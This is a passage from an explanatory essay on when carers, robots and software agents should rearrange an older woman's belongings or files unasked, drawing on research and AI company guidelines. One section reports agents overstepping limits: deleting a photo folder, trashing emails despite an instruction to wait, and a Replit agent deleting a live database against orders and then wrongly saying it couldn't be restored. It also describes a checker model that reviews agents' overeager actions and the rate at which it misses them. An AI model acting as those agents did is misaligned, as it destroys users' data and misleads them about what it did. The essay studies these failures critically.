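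The law makes a similar distinction. *The Good Samaritans of Oil and Gas*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, describes a dispute in Louisiana over whether oil and gas companies could use negotiorum gestio to deduct their costs from the owners' share of the proceeds. The state's Supreme Court held that they couldn't, because the doctrine covers only people who act "without authority." Someone with authority must rely on its terms. Similarly, an assistant with standing permission should consider what Ruth agreed to, rather than everything she might have approved.

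The terms therefore need some care. If Ruth says, "Deal with the old newspapers," the assistant might recycle the one with her friend's obituary in it. She could say instead, "Put newspapers more than a week old in the box by the back door, unless I've folded one open." This specifies which newspapers the assistant may move, where they should go and when to leave them alone. If the assistant moves one she wanted to keep out, she can easily get it back from the box.

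A standing refusal is just as useful. If Ruth says that nobody should ever move the bottles beside the kettle, she won't have to be asked about them again, and the assistant won't have to estimate anything. LookOut's users could make this kind of choice numerically, by setting the two probability thresholds themselves. Few people would want to choose between 0.95 and 0.97 for their kitchen, but Ruth could easily tell a robot to check with her about anything in the kitchen and to deal with the newspapers without asking.

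Permission can go out of date. Ruth may start keeping newspapers for the crossword, or forget that she agreed to the box. Each missing newspaper will then puzzle her as much as a change she hadn't asked for. The carer should write the permission down where Ruth can see it, go over it with her every few months, and stop relying on it if she keeps taking newspapers back out. The permission counts only if she was able to make that decision when she gave it.

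There is some evidence that people feel more in control of a robot if they have told it in advance what to do. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about four versions of a household robot. The first was fully autonomous and could do some tasks without a command if it perceived a need. The second learned from the user's demonstrations and then worked by itself. A professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth.

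After watching a video of the robot, participants imagined using each version and answered six questions about control, responsibility and similar matters. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5 and fitted a statistical model to the scores.

| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user operates it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 2.5 |
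| It is fully autonomous | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it remotely | 1.4 |

In the model, involving a third party, such as the manufacturer or an operator, reduced the sense of agency by about 2 points, while autonomous action reduced it by about 0.9. People therefore seemed to mind a robot acting by itself less than somebody else deciding how it would act. The predicted score for the version with a remote operator rose to 2.6 if people trusted the operator.

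Yang and colleagues concluded that a robot programmed by its user preserves the user's sense of agency even though it acts autonomously. But its score of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale, so it preserves agency only in comparison with the autonomous robot. The description of the taught robot also said that users could take over with a controller if they were unhappy with it, while the description of the autonomous robot didn't, so some of the difference may come from the controller rather than the teaching. For Ruth, this is a reason for any standing permission to include a way to stop the robot.

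Participants also ranked the four versions for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two autonomous versions. For fetching prescribed medicine after surgery or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves, and ranked the fully autonomous version last. Yang and colleagues think risk affects people's wish for control more directly than difficulty does, and cite organising medicine bottles as a task that is simple but risky.

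The participants were young, nearly all had some college education, and they were imagining a robot they had seen for 90 seconds. Their answers can't show how an 82-year-old would feel after months with one. But the pattern suggests Ruth might start by giving the robot standing permission for the newspapers and having it ask every time about the tablets.

### Why an assistant shouldn't wait for a request

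Doing nothing until Ruth asks would be simpler still. An assistant that followed this policy would never make an unrequested change or interrupt her with a question. But the policy would only work well if people asked for help when they wanted it, and they often don't.

In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people aged 22 to 52 a model to assemble with a robot arm. The researchers hid one piece in a cardboard box and showed the instructions on a tablet in grey instead of colour, so that everyone would need help. Participants only had to say "need help," and a person outside the room would answer.

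Participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising they needed it. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked. Participants showed signs of needing help for 28 percent of the time they spent on the task, and most became visibly frustrated or stressed. In interviews afterward, 13 said they were afraid of bothering the other person, and 7 said they were afraid of being judged.

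The researchers had created the need for help and told everyone exactly how to get it, but Ruth has neither advantage. She may not know that her carer would be happy to help with the counter, and she may worry that asking would suggest she can't cope.

An assistant should therefore not treat her silence as proof that she is satisfied. Suppose it starts with a 40 percent estimate that she would like help with the counter, and people who want such help ask for it only half the time. If she hasn't asked, the estimate falls to 25 percent (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60)). With the original values, that is still high enough to justify asking her, but far too low to justify clearing the counter.

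Participants predicted that they would find a robot easier to ask for help because it wouldn't judge them, though none of them received help from one in the study. Many thought a robot that helped without being asked would be useful or reassuring, but nine were concerned about help that came too soon, and five about help that never stopped. One pointed out that an expert wouldn't want help very soon.

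San Martin and colleagues also found that seven participants would rather have a hint than complete help. Five of them wanted the robot to point to the missing piece instead of bringing it. A robot in Ruth's kitchen could similarly wait until she had looked along the counter for about a minute, then tell her that her glasses were behind the bread bin.

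## Software agents that reorganise files, mail and settings

A software agent could rearrange everything on Ruth's computer in a minute or so while she is out of the room, whereas a robot in her kitchen moves one object at a time and she can hear it working.

### What differs from a home

An agent can move thousands of files with a single command, so even a small error rate matters. If it chooses the right folder for 99 percent of files and Ruth has 300 files on her desktop, it will misplace three on average and has only about a 5 percent chance of getting them all right.

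Ruth may also see nothing happen if the agent sorts a folder that she doesn't have open. Changes to settings are even harder to notice. If the agent turns off some notifications to give her fewer interruptions, the only sign is that certain messages stop appearing, and she may not know what the setting is called or that it exists. A mail filter keeps making changes after the agent has finished. If it moves everything that looks like a newsletter to a folder, it may also move a hospital's appointment letter three months later.

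Unlike someone rearranging a kitchen, a software agent can copy every file before it touches any of them, then restore the files exactly if it makes a mess. Copies don't help with a sent email, however. A synchronised cloud folder is also a poor substitute for separate copies, though many people treat it as a backup, because when an agent deletes a file on one device, the service usually deletes it on the others too. Typed delete commands usually skip the trash, where a file dragged there by hand would stay for a while.

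Even moving files can destroy them. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works by typing commands, to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed and the agent didn't check. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

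### What untidy files do for their owners

For *How do people organize their desks?* (1983), Thomas Malone asked office workers to explain how they arranged their papers. He distinguished files, which have titles and a logical order, from piles, which need not have either. Piles helped their owners find things, but also reminded them of things to do, as the roll of film by Kirsh's door did.

Malone also found that people piled papers because classifying them was hard. *From User Needs to Opportunities in Personal Information Management*, a later study of how people organise paper and digital documents, adds from earlier research that people lack the time to process everything and don't know what will turn out to be useful. So a file may be on Ruth's desktop because she hasn't decided how to classify it yet. An agent that files it makes that decision for her, and if she later thinks of the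 document differently, she will look for it in the wrong place.

Malone thought computers should do as much of the classifying as possible, for example by using the dates when people last opened things. But Malone also wanted computers to keep untitled piles, arranged by position, alongside the orderly files.

Like people with paper on their desks, early users of personal computers preferred to go to the place where they had left a file, partly because seeing it there reminded them of it. They also avoided elaborate filing schemes. Better search engines changed this less than one might expect. In *Improved search engines and navigation preference in personal information management* (2008), Ofer Bergman and colleagues found that people used search for only 4 to 15 percent of file retrievals, mostly when they couldn't remember where a file was. If an agent moves someone's files, that person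 can no longer find them where they left them, and may not remember the names to search for.

Email gives a different result. *Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (Whittaker et al., 2011) reports on more than 85,000 attempts by 345 people to find old messages. People who had built complex folders relied on them but were no more successful, and searching was more efficient. This weakens the case for protecting every existing folder, and weakens the case for making new ones even more. An agent that can find any message or file when Ruth asks for it gives her most of the benefit of a tidy computer without moving anything.

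These studies mostly involved people at work, and they predate agents that can find a document from a vague description. Some of Ruth's files are surely just leftovers, but icons can also carry information, as her medicine bottles do. Suppose she drags each bill to the right side of the screen once she has paid it. The agent can read every bill and still not know which ones she has paid. If it puts the bills in a folder and later moves them back, the files will be intact, but the computer may line them up in a new order, erasing her record of what she has paid.

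### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes an example very close to Ruth's case (OpenAI, 2025). A user asks for help cleaning up a desktop, and the assistant misunderstands the task and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the Model Spec suggests working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and asking clarifying questions where appropriate.

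OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This gives an agent more room to act on its guesses, but the new Spec also limits what it may do with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." The model may point out that a user could regret something, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made."

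Under the Spec, an agent that correctly predicts that Ruth would agree to a tidy desktop still doesn't have her agreement. This counters the expected-value rule, under which a sufficiently confident assistant acts without asking. According to Mowshowitz, the agent should check with her when it sees an opportunity she might want.

The Spec tells models to treat side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise," even if the task looks like a test. An agent therefore shouldn't delete Ruth's photographs on the assumption that they are part of a simulation. OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the "user" level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that Claude Opus, an AI model, judged that it makes no practical difference. The change could be convenient for Ruth, who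 could tell the agent to stop reporting every bank statement it files, but she could also waive a protection without realising what it was for.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, relies more on comparisons with a conscientious professional, who stays within the scope of what they have been "asked and authorized to do." Anthropic holds behaviour that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested behaviour. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one in a program, it should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" them, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work but asked for only one repair. Similarly, an agent asked to fix the printer on Ruth's computer would mention the crowded desktop but leave it as it was.

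Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it carries on or making choices that are clear and reversible. It should take special care with potentially destructive actions, and the moment just before one is when stopping to ask is most likely to be worth the delay.

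Both companies broadly want the agent to notice a crowded desktop, tell Ruth and wait. OpenAI ranks its principles by who can override them, so Ruth can work out which ones she can change. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment, which may work better in cases nobody foresaw but gives Ruth less to point to if she disagrees with the result. Both documents describe the companies' aims, and a model can fall short of them.

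### What Dots and Muse do unprompted

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, went on sale in September 2026. Each has its own computer in the cloud and connects to the apps its user chooses. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI as saying that between requests a Dot "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the connected apps with tools that can't change anything. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, also reports that these tools are read-only.

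A read-only agent can't make an unrequested change. It can find Ruth's tax letter among 300 files and tell her the deadline without moving the letter from the desktop. An agent that can make changes can prepare one and wait for the user's approval, the division of labour that suited Ruth in the kitchen. One early tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes a Dot that notices a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

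Another example on the same page is less clear. A Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to "rearrange shifts," which could mean drafting a new rota for the organiser to decide on or changing the rota itself. Changing it would also alter the Saturday plans of volunteers who never agreed to have a Dot.

Users can extend what a Dot does on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences about actions, and a separate check before a Dot acts. A Custom Rule is a standing permission or refusal. Ruth's could be "Never move anything on my desktop." In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes a feature that lets American users pay for things inside ChatGPT, and reports that purchases also need approval.

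According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT tries to act in a connected app, the user may be able to deny the action, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account, or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. The third option is a sensible compromise, but it depends on someone's judgement of what is low-risk. Moving a file within one account can cause harm if the user kept it there as a reminder to renew her house insurance, even though that type of action looks safe.

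Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in the same month. Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments (Reuters, *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails*, 2026). It also remembers details of its user's life and works in the background, according to Lacsina in *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money*. Bell (2026) wrote in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* that Muse can perform tasks autonomously if its users trust it to.

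People who don't want an agent to reorganise their mail can give it less access. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how to share particular messages with the agent without giving it the whole inbox. If a user forwarded one confusing letter from the council, Muse could explain it but couldn't reorganise the rest of their mail. Limiting access this way is safer than telling the agent to leave other messages alone, because it doesn't rely on the agent following instructions.

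Amanda Askell, who wrote most of Claude's constitution, remarked in a comment quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* that a personal assistant either acts fully on your behalf, and could defraud you, or can't do anything useful. Software can offer permissions in between that human helpers have rarely had, such as reading without writing, or moving without deleting. But somebody has to choose them, and Ruth is more likely to accept the agent's default settings.

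### Three agents that went beyond the request

In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on people's files, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete some temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs, apparently while trying to rename it. The agent had used a typed command that bypassed the trash, and iCloud had already synced the deletion. Davidov recovered the photographs because Apple keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days. He publicly advised others to keep the agent away from anything that would be hard to repair.

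When asked about deletion, Davidov approved it for temporary files, as a reasonable person would have, but the software didn't confine the agent to those files. A safer design would limit an approval to the files on the list the user saw, so the agent would have to ask again before deleting anything else.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was much larger, and the agent began moving hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. Yue sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenClaw replaces the older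 part with a summary, and Yue concluded that this had removed her instruction to wait.

Afterward, the agent added a rule to the notes it keeps between conversations, telling it to show the plan and get approval before acting. This was nearly the same instruction Yue had already given it. The new rule was less likely to vanish, because the program reloads those notes, but it was still only an instruction. An agent with permission to read the inbox but not delete from it would have produced the same suggestions and done no damage.

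The third case, in July 2025, involved a business. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its backups and add a planning mode in which the agent couldn't change anything.

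Replit's changes were better than another warning to the agent, because an agent that can reach only a test database can't delete the live one, however badly it misjudges the situation.

These accounts come mainly from the users, and people post about disasters much more than about agents that filed everything correctly, so we can't tell from them how common such losses are. They do show that the users weren't especially careless. Two had given a clear instruction to wait, and the third had answered a specific question about deletion. Ruth would probably be less well protected than any of them, since she may not know where her backups are or how to stop an agent halfway through.

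### Experiments on unrequested help and overreach

Still, agents need not always wait to be asked. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers try three versions of an AI assistant. One answered only when asked. Another offered help unprompted, for example when the programmer seemed stuck. The third did the same but also showed where it was working and what it was doing. The second and third versions made the programmers more efficient than the first, but also interrupted their work. The interruptions were less of a problem when the programmers could see what the assistant was doing.

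*Need Help?* (2025), by Valerie Chen and colleagues, compared assistants that make suggestions with an ordinary chat window in a randomised experiment with several dozen programmers. The suggestions helped people get more done, but a version that made them more often was less popular, so the benefit depends partly on limiting how often the assistant makes suggestions.

In both experiments, the assistant usually made suggestions that the programmer could ignore, so the experiments are good evidence for telling Ruth about a missed deadline but weak evidence for moving her files. Programmers are also used to interruptions from their tools and can check a suggestion in seconds.

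An agent that helps unasked must also find the right problem. Yaxi Lu and colleagues trained a model to predict, from records of what someone was doing on a computer, whether they would accept an offer of help (*Proactive Agent*, presented in 2025). Its F1 score, the measure that Patel and Chernova used for robots, was 0.66 out of 1. In PROBE, a benchmark from October 2025, models had to search a fictional worker's emails, documents and calendar for an unspecified obstacle in the worker's way, then choose the right action to remove it. The best two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score much higher, but a higher score would not show that the worker wanted the obstacle removed.

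In *Just Do It!?* (2025), Erfan Shayegani and colleagues tested whether agents stop when they should. They wrote 90 computer tasks that were ambiguous, contradictory or harmful in context, where a sensible assistant would have asked a question or refused. Across nine models, agents pursued the goal anyway in an average of 80.8 percent of cases, a behaviour the researchers call blind goal-directedness. The researchers chose these tasks to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use, though an everyday request such as "tidy up my desktop" is also ambiguous.

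In March 2026, Anthropic described a checking system for Claude Code, its programming agent, in which a separate model reviews actions before they happen. The company was particularly concerned about "overeager" actions, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program. The agent finds branches on a shared server that match a pattern and tries to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

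The checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic had collected. The test was difficult because each action had looked helpful enough for an agent to attempt it. The miss rate is still a reason not to use such a checker instead of a backup. If a checker misses one overeager deletion in six, and Ruth's agent attempts one a year, she should expect to lose something about every six years.

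### The cost of asking too often

Asking permission for every change can make users careless. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of its permission requests. Perhaps the agent was nearly always right, but someone who has clicked "yes" forty times in a row is unlikely to read the next request carefully, even if it affects their photographs.

People can also respond by turning the questions off. OpenAI's safety researchers point out that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission, and OpenAI now has a separate agent review some requests in the user's place. An impatient user can instead choose what OpenAI's *Permission modes* calls full access, which lets the agent edit any file on the computer without approval. OpenAI warns that this significantly increases the risk of losing data. If a cautious agent irritates Ruth into granting full access,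 she could end up less safe than with an agent that asked fewer questions.

An agent can ask too many questions and still miss the important one. Users of Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, found that it kept handing control back to them. Futurism quoted one who called it "simply too slow" and complained that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to." An agent would do better to act freely on its own copies and drafts, where mistakes do no harm, and save its questions for the step that changes something belonging to the user.

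### Ruth's desktop

Suppose an agent with permission to read Ruth's files notices 300 files on her desktop, which she hasn't asked it to organise. It should start by reading the files without moving them, and sort them only in its own list.

| Files | Number | What the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Old bank statements | 120 | Put in a folder on the desktop |
| Photographs | 70 | Put in a folder on the desktop |
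| Recipes | 40 | Put in a folder on the desktop |
| Apparent duplicates | 20 | Leave both copies |
| Letters with a deadline | 9 | Leave, and tell Ruth the dates |
| Purpose unknown | 41 | Leave |

If she accepts the whole plan, 230 files will go into three folders, leaving 73 icons on her desktop instead of 300. A more ambitious agent could also clear the other 70 files, but they include nearly all the ones that could hurt her if moved, and she would gain very little from having them out of sight.

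Files with a deadline stay on the desktop because seeing them there may be how Ruth remembers them. The nine include the tax letter, a hospital appointment and the bank's letter about suspected fraud, which a careless program would file with the statements. Even if the agent recognises 95 percent of such letters, there is a 37 percent chance that it misses at least one of the nine. It should therefore leave any file that might have a deadline, including every file that mentions a future date or that Ruth has opened in the past month. Some recipes will stay on the desktop as a result, which does no harm.

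The 41 files of unknown purpose include a photograph of a telephone number and a document called "ask Anna." The agent could probably guess where to put them, but a guess is no use to Ruth if she relies on the file's current position to remember to ring Anna. The agent might ask her about a few of the files another day, but it shouldn't ask about all 41.

Deleting the duplicates would free a little space, which Ruth probably doesn't need. Two files with the same name may differ by one correction. Even if the copies are identical, she may keep one to look at and the other to send to her daughter. Researchers have devised penalties for side effects that are hard to reverse. These would at least discourage deletion, but here the agent can follow a simpler rule and delete nothing.

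The agent then needs to put the plan to Ruth in a form she can answer. It could say, "I could put your old bank statements, photos and recipes into three folders on your desktop. I'd leave everything else where it is and delete nothing. Shall I do just the recipes first, so you can see whether you like it?" She should be able to open the list of files to be moved and cross things off. If she doesn't reply, the agent should take that as a no and leave the files where they are.

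Starting with the recipes does Ruth no harm if it goes wrong, and it tests whether she can find a recipe once it is in a folder, which the agent can't learn from reading files. If she spends the next morning looking for the lemon cake recipe on her desktop, the photographs should stay where they are.

The agent should also ask whether the icons' positions mean anything and whether she has written anything down about her files. It cannot see the note on her monitor, which might say "bills on the right are paid."

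## Making the change, reporting it and undoing it

Sometimes an assistant has good reason to move Ruth's things, either because she has agreed or because waiting would cause damage. Suppose her carer finds water from a leaking pipe running along the kitchen counter toward the medicine bottles. Ruth is at the hairdresser and isn't answering her phone. The carer turns off the water and has to put the bottles somewhere dry.

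### From the first touch to the offer to put it back

The carer should first choose the smallest change that solves the problem. A tray on the kitchen table would keep the bottles as dry as a cupboard would, and Ruth can see them there from the kettle. The leak doesn't justify sorting out the rest of the counter, even though it is already half empty.

Next, the carer should record the original arrangement with a photograph and a note, because a photograph alone won't show what the positions meant. All the bottles are on the right of the kettle, which means Ruth has taken today's tablets, so the carer writes this down and puts the bottles on the right-hand side of the tray. The photograph belongs in Ruth's care notes rather than on the carer's own phone, because the labels show which medicines she takes. Biehl, Patel and Lee (2023), in *Toward the Design of Sensing-Based Medication Adherence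 Aids That Support Individualized Activities*, interviewed 20 people about their medicines and found that most considered managing them a very private matter. One didn't want a smart speaker announcing reminders while friends were visiting.

If Ruth were at home, the carer would tell her before moving anything and wait for her answer. Older people often wanted robots to do the same.

The bottles should stay in view. Ruth will look first in their old place beside the kettle, so the carer props a card there, clear of the water: "Ruth, your tablets are on the table. The counter was wet." If the bottles had to go in a cupboard, the door would need a label. Alzheimer Scotland's *Making your home dementia friendly* (2025) recommends adding a clear photograph of the contents, since dementia can affect reading.

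When Ruth gets home, the carer says, "I moved your tablets to the table because the counter was wet." The "I" is important because if the carer said only "Your tablets are on the table now," Ruth would have to work out who put them there, and she might suspect herself.

Finally, the carer offers to put the bottles back as soon as the counter is dry. Ruth shouldn't have to explain why she wants them back, or carry them herself.

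A robot could follow the same steps. A software agent would need to leave a note where the files used to be, list what it moved, and show Ruth how to reverse it.

### The case for saying nothing

Telling Ruth may hurt her confidence by reminding her that other people are looking after her. If the carer could help without her noticing, she might get the benefit without losing confidence. Some well-known evidence supports this.

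Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) asked couples to keep daily diaries while one of them prepared for the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. The examinee's partner recorded whether they had given support, and the examinee recorded whether they had received any. Support was visible if both recorded it and invisible if only the partner did, which happened on 35 percent of the diary days. Invisible support was associated with less anxiety and depression, and visible support with more anxiety.

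The support in such studies can be practical as well as emotional. *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment* (Shrout, Herman and Bolger, 2006) studied 68 law graduates and their partners in the month before the New York bar exam. It found that practical help also benefited the examinees when their partners reported giving it.

It's hard to separate cause from effect in diary studies. People may get more obvious support on days when they are visibly struggling, which would make the support look harmful. A 2007 experiment by Bolger and Amarel avoided this problem. Students had to give a speech to a panel of judges. Some received advice directly from someone secretly working with the researchers. Others heard that person ask the supervisor a question and learned something useful from the answer. Only the students who got help indirectly became less distressed.

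Later results are more mixed. *Does support need to be seen?* (2018) reports three diary studies with a total of 322 married couples. Visible support was associated with more anxiety on the same day, but also with greater relationship satisfaction. Invisible support had no significant effect that day. The next day, people who had received it were more satisfied with their relationship and, in the third study, with their partner's help with things like household chores.

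*The Paradox of Received Social Support*, a diary study of 67 couples, found that support, whether visible or invisible, was beneficial only when it responded to what the person needed. In *Can't you see I'm trying to help?*, Kent de Grey, Berg and colleagues (2021) followed 199 adults with type 1 diabetes and their spouses for two weeks. Overall, whether the support was visible made no difference to mood or blood glucose. Invisible support was associated with lower and steadier glucose only when relationship satisfaction was high.

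*Invisible versus Visible Social Support and Social Control*, a master's thesis by Tatar (2017), has the participants closest to Ruth's age. It covers 129 couples in which one partner had type 2 diabetes. The patients were 66 on average, and both partners kept diaries for 24 days. Invisible support had no detectable effect on the patients' mood or on their confidence about keeping to their diet. It was also less common than in the bar-exam study, which would make an effect harder to find.

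But patients were slightly less confident, by 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, when their spouses reported criticising or questioning their food choices and the patients hadn't noticed. Tatar suggests that spouses may also have done things like removing tempting food from the house, which could stop patients from learning to manage by themselves. That would be an unrequested change to the patient's kitchen, though the diaries didn't cover it.

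### Why a moved bottle is different

Invisible support doesn't justify moving Ruth's tablets without telling her, even if it works as well as Bolger and colleagues first thought. *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a later review, defines it as help given so indirectly that the person doesn't interpret it as help. The students in the speech experiment heard everything they needed to know, but didn't realise that the question had been for their benefit. If the carer says nothing about the bottles, Ruth doesn't learn the one thing she needs to know, which is where they are.

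She will also notice that they have gone as soon as she next makes tea. The change will then be visible but unexplained, so it can't have the supposed advantage of invisible support. None of these studies measured whether people could still find their belongings.

The research is still useful for deciding how to tell her. The carer can say "I moved your tablets because the counter was wet", which puts the problem down to the counter. Saying "I moved your tablets so you wouldn't get in a muddle" would show Ruth that the carer thinks she can't cope, without helping her find the bottles. The carer can also do many helpful things without drawing attention to them, such as washing a cup or tightening a loose screw on the grab rail, because Ruth doesn't need to know about them to find her way around.

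### If she won't remember being told

A person with more serious memory loss than Ruth may agree to a change and be confused by it a few hours later. Age UK's *At home with dementia* (2016) warns carers that people may forget having agreed. It recommends involving the person as much as possible, discussing only one or two things at a time, and agreeing changes early to allow time to get used to them.

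A written note can let the person reread the explanation when nobody is there to repeat it. Age UK advises placing notes where the activity happens, so a note about tablets belongs by the kettle if that is where the person takes them. It helps if the person writes the note, since they may trust their own handwriting more than a stranger's. The note must also be true, so writing "You chose this" is deceptive if the daughter made the choice.

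If the person asks again, the carer should give the same short explanation again. "I told you yesterday" adds nothing except embarrassment.

The new place should also stay the same from one visit to the next. If one carer puts the bottles on the table and the next moves them to the windowsill, the person has to learn two new places in a week. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making your home dementia friendly*, a booklet written for people with dementia, suggests asking visitors to put back whatever they take out and return furniture to its place before they leave. Visitors shouldn't sort out cupboards unless the person is sure they want it done, and then they should do it together.

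The Alzheimer's Society also recommends removing clutter and rugs. Alzheimer Scotland advises leaving out only what the person needs, such as a cup, a spoon and a few tea bags. For Ruth, this might mean clearing away the things around her bottles, if she agrees, and leaving the bottles where they are.

Relatives can help without taking over. Ruth's daughter may remember that the bottles have stood by the kettle since her father died, or notice on the phone that Ruth sounds confused. The carer should still ask Ruth first, and speak to her directly even if she wants her daughter there. If Ruth and her daughter disagree, the carer should note what each of them said, because "family happy with new place" could easily hide that Ruth wasn't happy with it.

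It is safer to try a change before making it permanent. A chair can stay in the spare room for a fortnight before anybody gives it away. Ruth should know when the trial ends, and the old arrangement should return if nobody decides otherwise. Alzheimer Scotland advises establishing routines and labels early and warns that they may not work if people leave them too late. This is a good reason to ask Ruth about useful changes now, though it doesn't justify rushing her.

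### Signs that a change has failed

People don't always say that a change is making life harder, so the carer needs to watch for other signs:

- **Searching.** Ruth goes to the old place first, opens several cupboards, or asks where something is. This is normal for a day or two but should become less frequent.
- **Moving things back.** She may be acting out of habit, or she may be refusing politely.
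- **Avoiding a room.** If she stops sitting in the living room after somebody moves her armchair, she may no longer feel steady or comfortable there.
- **Missed medicine.** The number of tablets left is too high. If it is too low, she may have taken some twice, which can be more dangerous.
- **New requests for help.** She asks the carer to fetch something that she used to get for herself.

The last sign is easy to mistake for success. If Ruth has started asking for help only because she can't find her tablets, a carer may still be pleased that she is asking.

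People can easily miss a dose when their medicine is in the wrong place. Biehl and colleagues surveyed 200 Americans and found that 53 percent missed at least one dose a year because the medicine was in a different location, and 29 percent missed at least one a month for that reason. Some of them were probably away from home, and most were much younger than Ruth.

How long to watch a change depends on how often the person uses the thing. For something Ruth uses every day, a week gives her several chances to get used to the change and usually includes a weekend, when her routine and her carers may differ. Something she uses once a week needs at least a month. The torch she keeps for power cuts is used too rarely for a trial to be useful, so it should stay by her bed. Even if the first week goes well, the carer should check again a month later, when the novelty has worn off and any extra reminders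 have stopped.

A clear refusal ends the trial at once. If Ruth says she wants the bottles back, the carer puts them back and, as with the rug, drops the matter unless something important changes. If she moves them back without comment, the carer should ask her about it. If she does so a second time, the carer should treat that as a no. Someone who can't explain their objection can still show it by becoming distressed or repeatedly undoing the change. Only a serious hazard would justify looking for another, milder solution.

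### A week with the bottles on the table

By Tuesday morning, the plumber has fixed the pipe and the counter is dry. The carer offers to put the bottles back, but Ruth's daughter thinks they should stay on the table, where the kettle can't splash them. Ruth says she doesn't mind trying it for a week. They agree that the bottles will go straight back if she misses a dose.

Research wouldn't have settled where the daughter should put the tablets. Gualtieri, Steinfeldt and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,673 adults for *The Impact of Home Medication Management Practices on Medication Adherence*. The odds of having forgotten a medicine in the previous two weeks were 48 percent higher among people who used a kitchen cabinet, 38 percent higher with a kitchen counter, and 40 percent lower with a nightstand drawer. But most respondents were under 40, and the survey can't show that the location caused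 the forgetting. Ruth takes her tablets with her tea, so a bedroom drawer would probably be a bad place for them.

The carer needs to know how well the old place worked. *Medication Management Strategies to Support Medication Adherence*, an interview study of older adults, notes that with an ordinary bottle, people can tell whether they have taken a pill only by counting. Ruth's side-of-the-kettle system is a clever way around this. With her permission, the carer counts the tablets and finds exactly the number that should remain after the previous 20 days. Ruth had made no mistakes in that time, unless a missed dose and an extra one cancelled out.

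The log for the week, with invented figures, looks like this. A search means that Ruth looked somewhere else before she found the bottles.

| Day | Bottles at breakfast | Searches | Times Ruth moved them back | Missed doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Table | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | Table | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Thursday | Table | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | Table | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Saturday | Beside the kettle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
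| Sunday | Beside the kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | Beside the kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Wednesday, Ruth carried the bottles back to the kettle. When the carer asked why, Ruth laughed, said it was habit and returned them to the table. On Friday, the carer arrived late, at eleven, and found that Ruth had drunk her tea without taking her tablets. The carer rang the pharmacist to ask whether Ruth should take them late, and put the bottles back beside the kettle.

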